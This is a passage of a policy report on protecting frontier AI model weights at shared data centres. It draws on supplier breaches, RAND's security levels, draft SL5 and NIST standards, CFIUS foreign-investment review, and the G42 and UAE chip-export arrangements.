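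The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. The records still contained credentials, and these led to a tampered software extension that Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours on October 29. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all of these incidents. By mid-November, Fireworks had not said how its own credentials first leaked.

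The second intrusion at Fireworks came through the company's own cloud provider, so some customers lost data through their supplier's supplier. Fireworks detected it the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), and later switched off its self-service tools for uploading and downloading datasets. Uber, the customer, had to file notices with state attorneys general about the stolen licence data.

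### What to ask of the map

Several of these suppliers could reach much more than their work required. Fazio needed access to send bills, and Microsoft intended its key for consumer accounts. The person drawing up a map can miss this extra access by recording only what each contract describes. For every entry in the system access column, they should ask what else the party can reach from there and who has tested the answer. At the example site, the repair firm needs to reach the controller of one failed server. If the management network connects 500 servers and nothing stops a technician's laptop from reaching the others, the map should list all 500.

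A developer also needs to know which log would show a party reading the weights, and whether it can see that log without asking. The State Department could write its rule only because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to mailboxes. Few, if any, of the other victims had the same log. When the US Commerce Department learned that it was also a victim, Microsoft switched on the better logging but could not supply logs for earlier weeks because it had not collected them. British investigators had the same problem and struggled to verify Microsoft's account of the earlier activity. CIO Dive reported that Microsoft made the enhanced logs free in July 2023 after criticism from lawmakers.

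The map should also record how long each log is kept. Microsoft dated the first access to May 15, but its logs normally went back only 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier. If a site keeps its logs for 30 days and discovers an intrusion six weeks after it began, it has no record of the first 12 days, which would show how the intruder got in.

Then there is the question of who would tell the developer about a breach, and how soon. The first notice may also be wrong. Fireworks told the software company Notion on November 2 that intruders had accessed some data, which turned out to be test data. It warned on November 6 that customer data might be affected, and confirmed the final list on November 8, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Mixpanel took until November 25 to give OpenAI the affected data, as Techlomedia (2025) reported. The gaps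 in four of the cases were:

| Customer and supplier | Supplier knew of a breach | Customer received | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Fireworks | October 6, 2026 | Notice on October 9 | 3 days |
| US Commerce Department and Microsoft | June 16, 2023 | Notice on June 23 | 7 days |
| OpenAI and Mixpanel | November 9, 2025 | The affected data on November 25 | 16 days |
| Notion and Fireworks | October 6, 2026 | First notice on November 2 | 27 days |

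The gap for Notion would be nine days if the intruders took its data in the second breach, on October 24. Suppliers have some reason to wait, since they may not yet know whose data was taken. Microsoft held back details from the US cybersecurity agency CISA because it was still unsure of the cause. Laws and contracts can set deadlines for notices, but the developer should also know which connections it can cut on its own when it only suspects a breach. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks within a day of the first notice, while it still believed no customer data was involved.

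No single company in these cases had both the evidence and the duty to protect the whole chain. Target's certificate did not cover the system its contractor used. Microsoft knew who the victims were, but laws and contracts limited what it could tell the government without their consent. The map should therefore name the company that would lead an investigation and the clause that obliges the others to hand over their evidence. It should also mark any connection that no party's security certificate covers. At the example site, the operator might have a certificate for the building and the cloud provider might have one for its servers, while neither covers the laptop the repair firm brings in.

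### How far the comparison holds

Model weights are much larger than what most of these intruders took. The criminals who breached Target copied out 11 gigabytes over about two weeks. At that average pace, copying the 2 terabytes of weights at the example site would take about seven years. A thief who rounded the weights to 4 bits each would still need almost two years.

But the thieves probably moved slowly by choice. They sent the data out during the day, presumably to hide it among the ordinary traffic of a busy shop network. A connection of 1 gigabit per second, which is modest for a data centre, could carry all the weights in under four and a half hours:

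2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 16,000 seconds

Even the shortest gap in the table, three days, would leave time to copy the weights 16 times. Notice from a supplier would almost certainly come too late to stop such a theft, though it could help the developer change its passwords and find out what happened. The size of the weights makes them harder to steal only if something at the site limits the flow of data or someone notices a large transfer while it is running.

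Patient intruders have also stolen large amounts of data. According to the indictment of the two alleged members of APT10, the group stole hundreds of gigabytes from technology companies and government agencies. That is close to the size of a heavily rounded copy of the example site's model, which is half a terabyte, although the group took the data from dozens of victims over many years.

Weights also have the advantage that few people and machines need to read them. Card numbers had to pass through the tills of every Target shop, and officials needed to open their email from anywhere. A developer can keep its weights on a limited set of machines and let only a few people access them directly. This advantage shrinks with every checkpoint and every additional group of chips that serves the model. It also shrinks when a developer gives a copy to a supplier, as some of Fireworks's customers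 had done.

These breaches most closely resemble the theft of the small secrets that protect the weights. In most of them, the intruder stole a login or key and used it to reach something bigger. Storm-0558 needed only one key to reach mailboxes around the world, and nobody has established how the group got it. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, short enough for an employee to copy onto a scrap of paper. A site that encrypts its weights must therefore protect the keys at least as carefully as the weights, and the map should show who can reach them.

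The attackers' motives also limit what the recent AI breaches can show about the risk to weights. The group linked to Fireworks resells stolen access, which requires no copy of the weights. Greig reported that Google's investigators found stolen access that ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. A state that wants to run a model without the developer's controls does need a copy, and the state groups behind Cloud Hopper, SolarWinds and the Microsoft thefts all went undetected for weeks or years.

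## Choosing the level of protection

The security each party needs depends on who might try to steal the model. Defences that would stop a criminal gang may hardly slow an intelligence agency, and defending against one costs far more. Developers, governments and journalists mostly discuss the choice using the five security levels that RAND published in 2024.

### RAND's five levels

Sella Nevo and his co-authors at RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from attacks on outdated software to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. They also sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, with each class able to do everything the class below it can.

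The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attackers, according to how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary defences. If a class scored above 1 for a method, the matching security level had to include measures against that method.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures that start here |
|---|---|---|
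| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | A second login step; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive actions; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies | Vetting of investors; four independent layers |
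| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

A site whose defences usually stop an attack can still be breached if it faces many attempts. If its defences stopped 95% of operations by one class of attacker, and ten groups of that class each tried once, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

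For a shared site, the biggest change is from SL2 to SL3. SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A site where several companies send in staff can hardly ignore them. SL3 also requires suppliers to be as secure as the developer, and RAND wanted the developer to monitor the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, a rule that would have covered Target's refrigeration contractor.

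Independent layers are harder to count when several companies provide them, because layers that rely on the same remote support software should count as one.

Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for state agencies. A site can therefore stop criminals very well and still have no defence against some of the methods that a state would use. RAND also assumed that the thief would be a foreign state working in secret. It warned that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services are willing to act against companies there.

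The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted on limiting access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND said its lists of measures were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

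### Standards written since 2024

The most ambitious attempt to turn a level into detailed requirements is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft (version 0.1) from March 2026. In it, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a developer would need for the top level. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it brings together AI developers, data centre operators, chip companies and government representatives. The draft acknowledges the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, though this does not imply their endorsement.

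The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They may spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can draw on access their state has built up over decades. That budget is only 2.5% of the roughly $40 billion Oracle planned to spend on chips for Abilene. RAND added that a single operation costs such a state much less than the total suggests, because it can reuse tools it has already developed.

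The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and trained security staff. It is an overlay, a list of changes and additions to the US government's main catalogue of security controls. The buildings would follow parts of the US rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. The weights would sit in isolated enclaves with a physical limit on how much data can leave, and staff would need vetting according to their access.

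Thiergart and colleagues could not settle several questions, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between sites against a capable state. If nobody can secure them, a developer might have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives and give up spreading one training run over several data centres.

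Under the draft, every building on the isolated network must meet all the requirements, whoever owns it, and suppliers must pass their security duties on to their own contractors. The draft has no legal force, so a developer would have to write both provisions into its contracts.

RAND has also been working on a standard for SL3, the level that most shared sites would need to reach first. NIST's (2026) programme for a July 2026 workshop lists a presentation on the standard by RAND's Jair Aguirre. The same session included a talk by Bennett Tomlinson, co-author of NIST's draft SP 800-239, on a framework for a data centre security standard.

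Guo and Tomlinson limit that draft to the computing environment. At the example site, it would mostly cover the developer and the cloud provider, along with the repair firm whenever its technicians connect to the management network. It would barely cover the guards, the builder or the operator's door system. Comments on the draft closed in September 2026, and the guidance is voluntary for organisations outside the US government.

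A developer with sites in Europe should also check ETSI TS 104 033, a technical specification from a European standards body. Such specifications are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

None of these documents obliges a private data centre to reach a particular level. IAPS recommended a phased standard that would start from current best practice and build up to protection against states. Governments could then make a particular level a condition of buying computing or exporting chips, and companies could use the standard to prove their security to insurers and customers. For now, a developer that wants SL3 from its operator has to define that level in the contract.

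### Why ordinary certificates fall short

Many data centre companies already hold security certificates, but the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training, although they work well in the settings they were written for, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). The paper compared the needs of a centre that trains frontier models with standards including ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a service company's controls.

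Ordinary standards concentrate on inspecting traffic as it enters and leaves a building, but most of the traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips. It moves at speeds that may make inspection impractical, and the networks joining the chips have no obvious point at which to inspect it. Another mismatch is that a company may treat checkpoints as routine backups, although each is a portable copy of the model. The standards also lack shared terms for events such as the theft of weights, so two companies may classify the same incident differently.

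The Foundation for American Innovation reached these findings for the simplest case, a data centre with one tenant and one owner. At a shared site, a certificate can also cover only part of the network, as in the Target breach. When a party at the example site presents a certificate, the developer should ask which rooms, networks and staff the assessor examined and whether the assessor considered the weights.

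Until a better standard exists, the think tank suggests starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where AI hardware needs something different. It would class checkpoint storage and the management network among the site's most sensitive systems. At the example site, the repair firm's laptop would then be in the same category as the developer's own access to the weights.

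### What developers promise and what they have reached

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic describes on its website as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026), provides for risk reports and external review of them. Version 3.4 took effect in July. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures against weight theft that the company introduced with the release of Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are Anthropic's own, and their numbers do not correspond to those of RAND's security levels, so ASL-3 protection is not evidence that a site has reached SL3.

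*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes an August risk report in which Anthropic said its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, yet had good enough security for models at least as capable as Opus 4.

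At a shared site, the scope of the developer's promise depends on who counts as a sophisticated insider. The cloud provider's administrators and the operator's engineers have authorised access and know the systems well, but none of them works for the developer. If the exclusion for sophisticated insiders applies to them, the promise does not cover theft by many of the people best placed to take the weights. Even if the promise included them, it would bind only the developer. The operator and the repair firm would have to meet its terms only where their own contracts repeat them.

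Outside assessments suggest that the leading developers are still around SL3. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the report as placing both below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Without that access, reviewers could miss both strong protections and weaknesses.

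The result resembles an older estimate from *Security*, a May 2025 talk in which the Task Force's co-leader guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much further behind (Thiergart, 2025). Both estimates are rough, but if they are about right, the leading developers' security has risen by less than one level in 18 months, while their models have become far more capable and more worth stealing.

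These ratings also describe developers, which are only one of the parties at a shared site. A developer at SL3 may keep its weights on rented servers in a building at SL1.

### Setting the level at a shared site

The parties can choose a level and check it in five steps:

1. List every model whose weights will be on the site, including unfinished ones, and find the most capable.
2. Decide which class of attacker would make a serious effort to steal that model, and take the matching level as the target.
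3. Use the access map to find every party with a route to the weights, and apply the target to all of them.
4. Rate each of those parties on evidence. A party that cannot produce any gets the lowest rating.
5. Take the lowest rating as the site's real level, and compare it with the target.

The first step includes unfinished models because a checkpoint can become the most capable model on the site partway through a training run. The list should also include models the site may hold later, since the leases run for 15 years at Abilene and 20 years in Ohio, long enough for many generations of models. The target level of protection can fall as well as rise, because a model no longer needs protection from states once anyone can download an equally capable one for free.

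RAND's levels help with the second step by matching measures to attackers, but RAND does not say which models need which level, so the developer has to decide. A useful test is what a state would gain by running the model without the developer's controls. The SL5 draft's main case is a developer close to automating AI research, because a thief could use the stolen model to speed up its own progress. RAND suggested protecting a potentially dangerous model by default until someone has assessed it.

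The rule of the lowest rating follows from RAND's point that different methods of attack can be separate routes to the same weights. Strong protection on one route does not make up for weak protection on another. A single extra copy in a less secure place can undo the protection of all the others.

Suppose the developer at the example site decides that a foreign state would want its model, and sets the target at SL4. An assessor then examines the eight parties and gives these invented ratings:

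| Party | Route to the weights | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own software and storage accounts | SL3 |
| Cloud provider | Management network, servers and storage | SL3 |
| Operator | Entry to every server hall | SL2 |
| Guarding firm | Control of every door | SL2 |
| Repair firm | Management network and server halls during repairs | SL1 |
| Builder | None, as long as its badges do not open finished halls | Not rated |
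| Infrastructure fund | None of its own | Not rated |
| State fund | None of its own | Not rated |

The site's actual level is SL1, three levels below the target. Even if the developer spent heavily to bring its own systems up to SL4, the site would stay at SL1, because a thief could steal the weights through the repair firm.

Removing the repair firm's route to the weights is probably the cheapest improvement. Before a technician arrives, the cloud provider could clear the weights from the failed server and disconnect it from the other machines. It could then escort the technician through the hall and check the server before reconnecting it. If these steps worked, the repair firm would no longer count towards the site's level, which would rise to SL2. Bringing the operator and the guarding firm up to SL3 would then raise the whole site to SL3. Paying for SL4 would make sense only after that,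 and all four remaining parties would have to reach it. SL4 also requires vetting investors, which would bring the two funds and the builder back into the assessment.

If the site cannot reach the target before the weights arrive, the developer can run a less capable model there, wait, or accept the risk. Someone senior should sign off on accepting the risk and set a date to review that decision, because a temporary exception can otherwise easily last as long as the lease.

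The rule simplifies how real attacks work. It may rate a site too low if a thief would have to get past several companies' defences on one route, or too high if a thief can combine weaknesses at two suppliers, as in the Mythos case. The rating still helps in deciding what to fix first, and it keeps people from treating the certificate of one party with strong security as a rating of the whole site.

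If a small company with an ordinary model shares a network with a developer that needs SL4, the small company has to meet SL4 too, and it will reasonably object to paying to protect somebody else's weights. The alternative is to give it a separate hall with its own networks and staff, so that none of its people or systems has a route to the more valuable model. Separation also costs money, but the developer that needs it can pay.

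### What a higher level costs

Security at the upper levels slows people down. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than SL3, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration most. Thiergart argued that the strict separation of information in most US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that government clearances take too long. Few engineers would agree to move to a remote site to work beside the machines. She left open whether a developer could serve customers at all at SL5.

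Delays in construction can cost even more. If the chips planned for Abilene lost their $40 billion value evenly over five years, each month of delay to add a security feature would waste about $670 million. A developer that falls behind its competitors loses more than that, and a country may fear falling behind a rival state. These pressures help explain why companies open halls and plan to improve their security later.

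But some improvements cannot be left until later. IAPS found that building security in at the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it afterwards, and is sometimes the only option. Shielding, for example, is hard to add to the walls of a hall full of working servers. Changing the chips takes even longer, because hardware security features take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a customer who waits until the design is finished can no longer influence it.

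A company will also spend only so much to prevent harm that falls mostly on others. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not leave it to business decisions. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software and building methods. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a set level of security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that developers could already do much more, and that governments should require them to.

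The Task Force's plan offers a way to resolve part of the disagreement, because it lets a site build for a high level of protection at the start and impose the most disruptive working rules only when a model needs them. The timing is still tight. The draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. That may be before SL5 is available anywhere, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the current path it probably will be.

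The building at the example site should be ready for SL4 from the first day, with separate halls for separate tenants, a management network that the cloud provider can isolate, and space for extra equipment at the points where data leaves. The contracts should be ready by then too, because a 15-year lease is about as hard to change as the building. They should let the developer raise the required level when a more capable model arrives, and specify how quickly each party must comply and who pays. Rules that mainly slow down daily work, such as stricter limits on who may use the weights for research, can start later, provided that the parties have rehearsed the change and know how long it takes.

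## Limiting what foreign investors and host governments can reach

A site that aims for SL4 has to vet its investors, and some of the largest investors in data centres are foreign states. A foreign state can get close to a developer's weights by buying a stake in a site in the developer's country, where the developer's government can review the purchase and attach conditions. It can also host the site, which gives its police, courts and intelligence services power over everyone who works there.

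### How the US reviews foreign stakes

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments that examines foreign investments for national security risks. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block one. CFIUS looks mainly at the rights that come with a stake, so a small stake may need review when a larger one does not.

Under the rules, an investor has *control* of a company if it can decide important matters for it, whether or not it ever does. These matters include major borrowing, large contracts and the appointment of senior managers. An investor can have control with well under half the shares if a contract gives it a decisive say.

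A stake without control can still be a *covered investment* if the US business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Any one of these rights is then enough to trigger review:

- access to technical information that the company does not publish
- a seat on the board, a place there as an observer, or the right to nominate someone to either
- a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting shares

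A *passive* stake carries none of these rights and generally escapes review. State funds often invest as limited partners, who put money into a fund that somebody else manages. *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that state funds may keep such stakes passive enough to limit CFIUS's jurisdiction.

An investor in which a foreign government holds 49% or more must also notify CFIUS before taking 25% or more of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. Britain and many EU countries have their own review systems, with different thresholds.

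According to Morgan Lewis, data centres are most likely to come within CFIUS's remit when they hold sensitive personal data or serve government and defence customers. Having a large number of AI chips does not automatically make a data centre a sensitive business. A minority stake in a site that holds frontier weights might therefore need no review, even if it gave the investor drawings of the network. The absence of a CFIUS case does not show that anyone has checked the investor.

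### Remedies for foreign ownership

The US government has a separate set of remedies for companies that handle classified information and have foreign owners. Officials call the problem foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and they choose a remedy according to how much power the foreign investor has. From weakest to strongest, the remedies are:

| Remedy | When officials use it | What changes |
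|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor cannot appoint a director | The board formally commits to keeping classified information from the investor |
| Security control agreement | The investor has a board seat but no control | At least one independent director with a US security clearance joins the board and helps oversee security |
| Special security agreement | The investor controls the company | Independent directors must outnumber the investor's own, and the most secret material may need a further government decision |
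| Proxy agreement | The investor controls the company | Cleared US citizens vote the investor's shares |
| Voting trust | The investor controls the company | Cleared US citizens vote the shares and also hold the legal title to them |

The biggest step is from a special security agreement, under which the foreign investor still helps run the company, to a proxy agreement, which excludes it from ordinary business. Under a proxy agreement, the investor still collects the profits and has a say in a few events such as a sale or bankruptcy. Companies under the stronger agreements usually also have to record visits, calls and emails between their staff and the foreign parent.

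None of these remedies applies automatically to a data centre that holds a commercial model, because the weights are not classified. A developer can still write similar terms into a lease or a shareholders' agreement if the investors accept them. Like the remedies they copy, these terms would cover votes and information but not the company's dependence on the foreign owner's money. Independent directors who need that money for the next building may still be reluctant to displease the owner.

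### The T-Mobile penalty

In 2024, CFIUS fined the phone company T-Mobile $60 million, its largest penalty up to then, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The German company Deutsche Telekom owns most of T-Mobile, which signed a national security agreement with CFIUS in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. CFIUS determined that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to take appropriate measures against unauthorised access to certain sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly.

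T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was joining its systems to Sprint's. Sweeting reports in *T-Mobile fined $60m over data security violations* that the data came from a small number of requests by law enforcement. Some of it went to the wrong agency. The company said there had been no breach or malicious activity.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Deutsche Telekom or the German government saw the data. CFIUS penalised T-Mobile for breaking its promises, without having to show that the foreign owner had gained anything. That makes such an agreement attractive to a developer, which would probably never be able to prove what a foreign state had learned.

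The speed and size of the penalty are less reassuring. CFIUS issued its first penalty notice in 2023, about two years after the last incidents, and settled the case a year later. The fine was about 0.3% of the $23 billion that T-Mobile paid for Sprint. A similar fine against a data centre company would come long after a thief had copied the weights.

### G42, Microsoft and Stargate UAE

When the weights go abroad, the developer's government has to bargain for changes at the site because it cannot simply order them. The longest public record of such bargaining concerns G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. According to Fortune (2024), G42's chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). An access map would therefore list him under both the company and the host government.

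G42 once had extensive links to Chinese companies. To get American chips, it gave up its Chinese investments and scrapped Chinese hardware that a representative valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although much of it had already lost value. These details come from CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by members of a group of US scholars who visited the UAE in late 2024. Microsoft officials told the scholars that Microsoft staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed.

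CSIS also gave reasons for doubt. The Chinese investments reportedly went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees. G42 shared ownership of its data centre builder, Khazna, with the state telecoms company e&, which was still working with Huawei.

In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the companies, which consulted both governments as they wrote it. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. It also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data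 centres*.

CSIS researchers toured one of G42's data centres. Company documents listed more than 100 controls from NIST's catalogue, in addition to the conditions in US export licences. The researchers found no evidence against the companies' claim that the site matched ordinary US commercial standards. But they could not judge how well the controls worked in practice, and they questioned whether commercial-grade security would be enough against state attackers. A site at that level would be well short of SL4.

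Copies of some leading models' weights are probably in the UAE already. Microsoft uses its chips there to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own. By November 2025 it had US licences for chips equivalent to about 82,000 of Nvidia's older A100s. CSIS reported that Microsoft wanted to use its new UAE centres to run finished models, not to train models. This keeps unfinished checkpoints out of the country, but not the finished weights.

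Stargate UAE is a much larger project. G42 (2025) described it as a 1-gigawatt cluster that it is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners, on a campus planned for 5 gigawatts. When the partners announced the cluster in May 2025, they said that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. These two American companies would then have the closest access to the weights, while G42, which is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, would construct the building. The partners did not specify in these statements who will control the doors, the building systems and the management network. OpenAI would need to know this before it could say what G42 can reach.

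### The conditions on the chips

US officials at first licensed the most advanced chips only to American companies in the UAE, as Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported. In November 2025, they also allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

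The statement did not specify the requirements. In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, strongly supported the exports but asked the department to publish the requirements. Without the text, a developer cannot tell whether the requirements mention weights.

Semafor reports that G42 keeps its servers physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, uses hardware only from Western countries, and screens customers, workers and visitors. It also bars Chinese nationals from working in the data centres and uses sensors to detect unusual levels of computing that might mean a customer is training a dangerously large model. Separating the servers from the cooling system would help against any intruder who got in through a contractor. But most of the other measures aim to keep China out, and none would stop one of G42's own administrators who had orders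 to copy a file.

In February 2026, G42 announced plans for a "common operating picture", a system that would continuously verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track work on the chips down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a congressional committee that the project was a voluntary pilot and could give American policymakers "total transparency", according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026).

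The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the system as a pilot that already provides real-time visibility, but G42's announcement mostly describes plans. Developers should treat the system as a plan until an independent assessor has seen it working. They should also ask who can read the data and whether the monitoring software has accounts on machines that hold weights. If it does, intruders could get in through the software, as they did with SolarWinds' Orion.

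The terms changed again in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule that moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries and let certain recipients there have advanced chips without a licence:

| Recipient in the UAE | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence, with no end date |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until April 6, 2027; after that they must have become US companies or obtained a new approval |
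| Eight US companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, and their subsidiaries | No licence, with no end date |
| MGX | Licence needed; officials intend to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence or individual approval needed |

Two readings of the rule seem contradictory at first. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that limits on users and uses remain. For example, a supplier still needs a licence if the chips are going to a company headquartered in China. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the security conditions attached to earlier shipments no longer apply, and neither do limits on remote use from China.

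Both can be right. A ban on certain customers bars a company from serving them, while a licence condition can also require it to guard a door, keep a log or report an incident. Approved companies no longer need the licences that carried such conditions, and the new rule does not replace those conditions with a security standard for the halls where the chips will run. G42 may keep its measures anyway, and its agreement with Microsoft still exists.

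The 2027 deadline has shifted the bargaining to ownership. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported after the July rule that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Setting up a new vehicle in the US was another option, and G42 had made no final decision. An American majority would give US officials more oversight of the company, but the buildings would remain in Abu Dhabi, and most of the people with access to them would still have to obey Emirati law.

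### Rules for chips and rules for weights

US officials wrote most of these rules to stop China from getting American computing power. A chip is a physical object that somebody has to ship, house and power. It can do only one party's work at a time, and an inspector can count it. A thief can copy weights without removing any chips, so counting the chips would not reveal the theft.

Even if the example site followed all the chip rules described above, an administrator could copy the model over a modest connection in a few hours. The chips would remain in the right place, their users would be authorised, and the token count would be correct, because copying a file generates no tokens.

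| Measure | What it mainly protects | What it does against copying |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | Who receives the chips | Nothing, unless the conditions also cover site security |
| Limits on users and uses | What customers do with the chips | Very little |
| Common operating picture | Where the chips are and what they run | Might show an unexpected job, but not a copied file |
| Microsoft and G42's assurance agreement | Security at sites the two companies share | Could help a great deal, depending on its detailed terms |

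The US has written one export rule specifically for weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of the largest models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, but according to Covington the rule was still formally in place in July 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned that a later administration could start enforcing it again. Other export powers may also apply to a particular model or customer, so a developer should get legal advice before moving any weights abroad.

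The gap matters more as the US promotes exports of complete AI systems. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers full packages of chips, data centre equipment, cloud services, models and applications. The order requires each package to include measures to secure its models. According to Morgan Lewis, the department wants each group to show how it would comply with export controls and with policies on who may use the technology.

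A consortium like this could divide responsibility abroad as much as a shared site does in the US. The chipmaker, the cloud company and the model developer would each have made promises to the US government, but a promise to comply with export controls does not establish who is responsible if someone steals a copy of the weights. A developer that joins a consortium should have the proposal name the company responsible for the weights, and should make sure it can withdraw its model without the other members' consent.

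### Does the money bind the host, or the guest?

Supporters of foreign investment argue that providing capital does not in itself give an investor access, since a fund can own a third of a building without being able to enter it. They also argue that conditions on American technology tie the host more closely to the US. G42's record partly supports them. Few companies remove hardware on that scale to satisfy a foreign government, and in 2024 a White House official welcomed Microsoft's work there as an alternative to Huawei. The Middle East Institute adds that Gulf data centres would otherwise be less closely tied to American technology.

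Critics reply that foreign investors and host governments can exert influence in other ways. If they choose the managers, they can act through them without a password. A company may also come to depend on the host country. Microsoft plans to have spent $15.2 billion in the UAE by the end of 2029, which gives it reasons to avoid a quarrel with the government there. Just Security expects the July rule to increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. A host government may also be able to compel staff by law to give it access. A contract can forbid a guard to let officials into a server hall, but it gives him little protection if local law requires him to open the door.

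The host's past behaviour also matters. CSIS cites a Wired article about years of covert hacking and surveillance by the Emirati government and a state-controlled firm, DarkMatter, large parts of which G42 reportedly absorbed. This suggests that the skills needed to steal a model may be readily available, though it doesn't show that anyone in the UAE plans to steal one.

The claim that investment does not bring access seems right for an investor entitled only to a share of the profits, but it is much weaker for one with a board seat. Microsoft took a board seat at G42 along with its minority stake, and American officials counted on the partnership to change how G42 behaved. If a minority stake gives Americans influence over an Emirati company, an Emirati stake with similar rights should give Emiratis influence over an American one.

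Conditions bind the host only as long as the US has something left to withhold. G42 has to satisfy American officials again by April 2027. The UAE's government agencies have no such deadline, although a future US administration could change the rule.

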